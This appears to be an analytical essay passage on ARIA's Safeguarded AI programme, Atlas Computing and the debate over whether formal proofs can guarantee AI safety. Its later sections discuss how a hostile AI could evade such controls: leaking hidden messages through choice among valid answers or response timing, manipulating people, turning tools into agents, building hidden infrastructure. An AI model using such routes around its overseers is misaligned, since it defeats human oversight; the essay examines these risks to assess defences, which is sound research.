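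In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, including a planned £18 million award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected. General-purpose models would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, so a dedicated team was worth much less. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been good enough to win. ARIA moved the money to the scaffolding area, which it now calls tooling.

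ARIA then dropped the planned second round of cyber-physical projects and prioritised cybersecurity, although teams already funded could finish their work. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. This is a good reason to change course. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems whose operators choose to use one, so when attackers can get capable models without a gatekeeper, it makes sense to protect the software they are likely to attack.

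In the second version of the programme thesis, from May 2026, Nora Ammann gives another reason: an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Ammann had by then replaced Dalrymple as programme director, after helping to run the programme since before it began. ARIA says the change was Dalrymple's own decision, and Dalrymple has stayed on as a technical adviser.

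The overall budget is still £59 million, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects that will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from code on millions of Android devices to systems that contain AI agents. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a plan to work in eight-week sprints so that teams can keep adjusting their aims. Physical systems remain a later goal.

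### Where Atlas fits

Atlas grew from the same Open Agency Architecture. Miyazono and Dalrymple had worked closely together at Protocol Labs. LessWrong's wiki page *Open Agency Architecture*, last edited in April 2024, describes Atlas as "the org intended to house" the architecture. In its launch post that month, Atlas described the more modest aim of building prototypes and an ecosystem around ARIA's programme. It also said that Dalrymple was not an employee and that it had received no money from ARIA. No later ARIA grant to Atlas is known.

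ARIA planned to pursue basic research on specifications, models and verification, while Atlas planned to make tools that didn't depend on ARIA's results. Atlas imagined government departments using such tools, built on narrow AI, to speed up their reviews. Those departments and their suppliers would then find it easier to adopt whatever ARIA eventually produced.

Atlas also accepted in principle the need for a world model, and its launch post describes goals as states of such a model. But its main product was for specifying code, which requires a much smaller model. To prove that a sorting program works, engineers need to describe the programming language and perhaps the processor, but not the people who will read the sorted list.

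| Programme | What it would guarantee | What people must model | What counts as partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provably safe AI | Powerful AI and hardware cannot break stated rules | Software, chips, devices and anything else the rules mention | Securing particular systems, such as computers or biological laboratories |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | The AI meets a safety specification, or violates it with at most a stated probability | Every future effect that matters to the specification | A weaker guarantee, or one for a single setting |
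| Safeguarded AI, 2024 | An AI controller keeps the risk in a physical system below a limit | The grid, supply chain or other system | Success in any one technical area |
| Safeguarded AI, 2026 | Critical software and hardware meet their specifications | Mainly code and the machines that run it, with physical systems later | Verified components and open-source tools |
| Atlas | A program meets a specification that a person has examined | The program and the machine that runs it | Tools that speed up human review of AI output |

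ARIA's revised aims are much closer to Atlas's original ones. Both plans put software first and are expected to produce useful tools even if the larger vision fails. They also give people a similar role. Ammann writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA therefore wants tools that help people state their goals and find hidden assumptions and unusual cases, which is very close to the workflow Atlas proposed in 2024. ARIA planned some of these tools from the start but now gives them a larger place in the programme. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, and there is no sign that Atlas influenced it.

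Others in the field have moved in the same direction. At the end of 2025 the newsletter *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* changed its name to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) because its writer saw more promise in straightforward security work. In the same issue, the writer called for someone to fund an organisation that would help people state and validate specifications, and asked whether anyone was working on it. Atlas had already won its Schmidt Sciences grant for that purpose, so the question may reflect how little Atlas had released.

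The two programmes still differ in scope. ARIA continues to fund mathematics for modelling physical systems, whereas Atlas seems to have dropped its one early project in that area, the toxicity competition. By the time ARIA turned to software, Atlas had changed its strategy, and specifications were only one of many problems on its list.

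## Whether a proof can cover harm in the real world

When ARIA turned to software, it put off the hardest part of its original plan, proving things about the physical world. Writers on the forum LessWrong debated in 2024 and 2025 whether anyone can do that. Andrew Dickson predicted in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) that proofs won't provide strong guarantees against the main AI threats in the near term. Nora Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that Guaranteed Safe AI (GSAI) deserves serious investment, without claiming that it will succeed.

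### Modelling the world

A proof is about a system of symbols, and Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules to reason from. For example, engineers on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that no bug would make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would only cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

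Biology is even harder. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesisers to operate only with a proof of safety. According to Dickson, the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google scientists spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes.

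Omohundro replied that the plan never required anyone to prove which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would decide that and sign the approved sequences cryptographically. The proof would cover only the machine, which would reject unsigned sequences and erase its keys if anyone tampered with it. This is far more feasible, but it is narrower than parts of the 2023 paper, which also proposed limiting AI that designs biological molecules to designs provably safe for humans. The proof would not prevent harm if the board signed a sequence that later turned out to be dangerous.

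Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or faulty wire. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication to tie each certificate to a particular system, but accepts that buyers would still need reasons to trust the hardware.

Omohundro said that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience and that engineers have precise models based on them. Others in the thread answered that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental laws and rely on measurements instead. For example, someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out what ice does under high pressure. One commenter defended Omohundro's claim about physics but probably agreed that the gap between fundamental laws and engineers' models was a serious problem for formal verification.

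### Bounds instead of predictions

A better reply is that many proofs don't need a simulation. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, its energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² stays constant, where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The first term is never negative, so ½kx² can't exceed E, and x can't exceed √(2E/k). If the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 2 joules, we can prove that the weight will always stay within 20 centimetres of its resting point without knowing where it started or how fast it was moving.

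Ammann's main answer to Dickson, sound overapproximation, works in the same way. A model can be accurate without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be all that safety requires. But the model has to include everything that could break the bound. If a child pulls on the weight, the weight gains energy and can travel further than 20 centimetres.

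Ammann applies the idea to viruses. Researchers would check every protein that a virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells. They would model each pair in a tiny patch of cell membrane and reject the virus if any pair could let it into a cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says the wider system it belongs to is too hard for current technology. Still, the test would need vastly less computation than simulating a body.

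Ammann's model also covers only one route to harm, in which a sequence gets into human cells by itself. Dickson had noted that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly. A sequence could also code for a poison, or for a virus that kills crops. People would still have to find the other routes and model those too.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound approximations are feasible. A model in which anything can happen is sound because it includes every real behaviour, but it is vacuous because nothing can be proved safe in it. A useful model must exclude enough behaviour to make a safety proof possible without excluding anything that can really happen.

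At least one engineered system has a proof about its behaviour in the physical world. Researchers published a formal verification of ACAS X, which helps aircraft avoid collisions, in 2015. A commenter cited it in reply to Dickson, who had written that no such proof existed for any engineered system, and said the US Federal Aviation Administration now uses ACAS X. Another commenter, who had read the paper, noted that the proof covers only part of the problem and assumes that aircraft respond correctly and don't break down. ACAS X is a good counterexample to Dickson's general claim, but the motion of two aircraft is much simpler than a human body.

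### Modelling people

According to Ammann, GSAI is meant for AI systems that might be able to model and exploit human psychology. A commenter who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis asked for a sketch of a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another commenter answered by proposing to assume that no message below a certain number of bits can manipulate anyone, and then to limit how much the AI can communicate.

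The limit comes from Ammann's defence against hidden messages. If a task has exactly one correct solution, and the AI must prove that it is the only one, the AI can either give that solution or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. With 1,023 acceptable solutions, the AI has 1,024 options, including refusal, and its choice can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Over 100 such tasks, it could send 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text.

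Nobody knows how many bits are safe. The commenter who proposed the limit added that an AI could also leak information through how long it takes to answer, and that drugs and diseases affect psychology too. Ammann concedes that GSAI isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots and is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. So far the sceptics are right on this point. A system that returns unique answers to formal problems may be safe to consult, but limiting AI to such answers rules out conversation, one of its main uses.

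### What "guarantee" means

Dickson reads GSAI's advocates as promising a 0% failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé commented that this was unfair to the GSAI paper. The paper allows specifications that tolerate a small probability of harm, as in the power-grid example, and verifiers that only estimate the limit.

Dickson replied that Tegmark and Omohundro barely mention probability in their paper. He argued that a guarantee allowing even a 1% failure rate would be of little interest for a DNA synthesiser, since one failure could be catastrophic and people would try to cause it. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as one with almost 100%, and asked for counterexamples.

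Martínez Suñé is right about what the paper proposes. Whether a probabilistic guarantee is enough depends on whether the danger comes from accidents or from attackers. Suppose a synthesiser accepts a dangerous order with a probability of at most one in a million, independently each time. That is excellent protection against accidents, but an attacker who can place a million orders could succeed with a probability as high as 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Engineers could instead limit the total risk over a year, whatever orders come in, but they would then have to model every strategy open to an attacker.

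Allowing probabilities therefore keeps the claim defensible for systems such as power grids when the danger comes from weather and worn parts, but weakens it when the danger is hostile AI, which was Tegmark and Omohundro's reason for wanting proofs. Some supporters also think the name is too strong. One commenter who works on GSAI called "guaranteed safe" a misnomer and compared the approach to slices of Swiss cheese, with each safeguard covering holes in the others. Another commenter didn't think of GSAI that way.

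Dickson also expects any guarantee to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that this may be enough if a cautious backup controller is available. The proof then only has to show that the main controller will stay in a state from which the backup can recover for the next couple of steps. A monitor would also compare the system's behaviour with the model's predictions and switch to the backup if they diverged.

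Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless" if the guarantee were real. But even a real guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring tests whether the model is right. Monitoring helps only when there is time to recover, so it could help with a disconnected power line, which engineers can reconnect, but not with a released virus, which nobody can recall.

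### Whether it can compete and arrive in time

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a library that searches for inputs that make Python programs break their stated properties, and says about a million developers use it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, so they would verify what a model produces before it affects the world, not the model itself.

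He also doubts that developers can avoid the problem by building only tools. Developers who gave up machine learning would struggle to compete, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replied that developers can keep machine learning, as long as the AI accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs. This works only for problems that someone can state formally. Omohundro doesn't dispute that tools are easy to turn into agents, and concludes that people need infrastructure that a hostile AI can't subvert.

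A commenter on Dickson's post pointed out that a hostile AI could still build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro called the issue "potentially huge" and said the final version of the plan requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure. No government or company is close to imposing such a requirement.

Hatfield-Dodds's most telling complaint is that people arguing for GSAI discuss well-understood, closed domains when the question is whether it's feasible, but powerful general AI when the question is whether it's important. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow applications could together secure power, water and computer networks, which would limit the damage that people or AI systems could do. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't show that a guarantee for a power grid would help with an AI that operates outside the grid.

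Hatfield-Dodds also called GSAI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Ben Goldhaber thought this was unfair because the GSAI paper was less than a year old, ARIA and others were funding projects that would test the idea, and no GSAI researcher he knew of had promised significant projects in 2024. Several of them wanted to settle the concepts first and then use progress in autoformalization.

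Nearly two years later, the results are mostly in software. Microsoft has put verified cryptography into preview builds of Windows, and ARIA has moved new money to cybersecurity. No known public demonstration has shown a powerful AI controlling a physical system under a full GSAI certificate, and one is less likely soon because ARIA dropped its second round of physical projects. Goldhaber's defence, which was reasonable in early 2025, is now weaker.

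Both sides' forecasts have held up in part. In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026, and it now does. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to help little with modelling the world until superintelligence arrived. No AI is known to have produced a model of the human body that could support a safety guarantee. Unlike a mathematical proof, such a model would depend on measurements that nobody has made.

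### How the objections apply to Atlas

Windham and Miyazono have no known reply to Dickson or Hatfield-Dodds. Ammann thanks Miyazono for comments on drafts of the response, though Miyazono may not have agreed with all of it. Ammann also cites Atlas's agenda as a promising approach to cybersecurity. Miyazono's talk *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (2025) argues for verifying software as AI writes more of it, but its published summary doesn't mention the objections about the physical world.

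Dickson's point about incomplete rules hardly affects Atlas's main product. People wrote the rules of programming languages, so a model of a program can be complete in a way that a model of a cell can't. Dickson himself thinks verifying code is worthwhile, and it can work on a large scale when the rules are clear. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026), Cook describes an analysis of how data moves through Amazon's services. It lets the company ensure that the services encrypt all stored data and never log credentials.

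A formal specification can be wrong even when it is based on a published standard. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Two were in the formal specification of ML-KEM, which has a published standard, and the third was in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation describes as complete. This is one side's account of a bitter public dispute, but if it is accurate, it supports Atlas's emphasis on validation.

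A correct proof that software meets a good specification also leaves a lot uncovered when the software runs a physical device. In its policy paper, Atlas Computing lists pacemakers among the systems at risk from attacks and failures. Suppose engineers prove that a pacemaker's program always sends a pulse within a set time after the heart misses a beat. Each of the following faults could still injure the patient.

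| What goes wrong | Does the proof rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The program miscalculates the time since the last beat | Yes |
| The compiler translates the program incorrectly | Only if engineers have verified the compiler too |
| A memory fault changes a stored number | Only if the model includes such faults |
| The wire to the heart comes loose | No |
| A doctor chooses the wrong settings | No |

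Attackers can exploit these gaps. Omohundro's example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. It can expose secret keys even when the code contains no bug. Omohundro wants to extend the proofs to the electrical behaviour of memory chips. That means modelling physics again, but people design the chips and can make them easier to verify.

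A proof about one program doesn't protect the other programs it communicates with. A commenter on Dickson's post asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of apparently harmless requests. The proof would need a model of that server, including the bug. Atlas could reply that the server should have its own proof, but most software doesn't have one.

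The argument about failure rates matters less here, because a proof about code rules out violations of the specification within its model. But according to the description of a talk by Miyazono, Atlas was using the GSAI architecture to develop narrow AI systems with "quantitative safety guarantees". A tool for specifying code can help show that a program meets its specification, but it can't provide such guarantees for physical harm because it can't show how likely the program is to hurt someone.

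Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about competition don't count against Atlas much either, because companies can use its tools alongside general-purpose AI. His remark that better software security is "not really an AI safety agenda" is more relevant, though he later added that it can be part of one. Other commenters argued that security is essential to safety because thieves could otherwise steal powerful models. Atlas's tools could help prevent such theft, but they wouldn't stop an AI from talking an employee into handing over a password.

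Dickson's objections apply fully to the toxicity competition that Atlas proposed in 2024. Dickson quotes a footnote in the GSAI paper that gives toxicity as an example of a question physics alone can't answer, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. Omohundro's approved list would not help with molecules that nobody has tested. An overapproximation might reject every molecule that affects the body in a way known to be dangerous, but it would exclude many useful drugs and could still miss a poison that works in an unknown way.

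The competition could have produced good statistical evidence instead. Suppose a forecasting system declares many molecules safe, and laboratory tests on a random sample of 3,000 find none that are toxic. If at least 0.1% of the molecules it cleared were toxic, the chance of finding none in the sample would be at most about 5%, since 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. Omohundro accepts that tests can give such limits when the cases in use resemble the cases in the test. But someone looking for a new poison would search for molecules unlike those in the sample.
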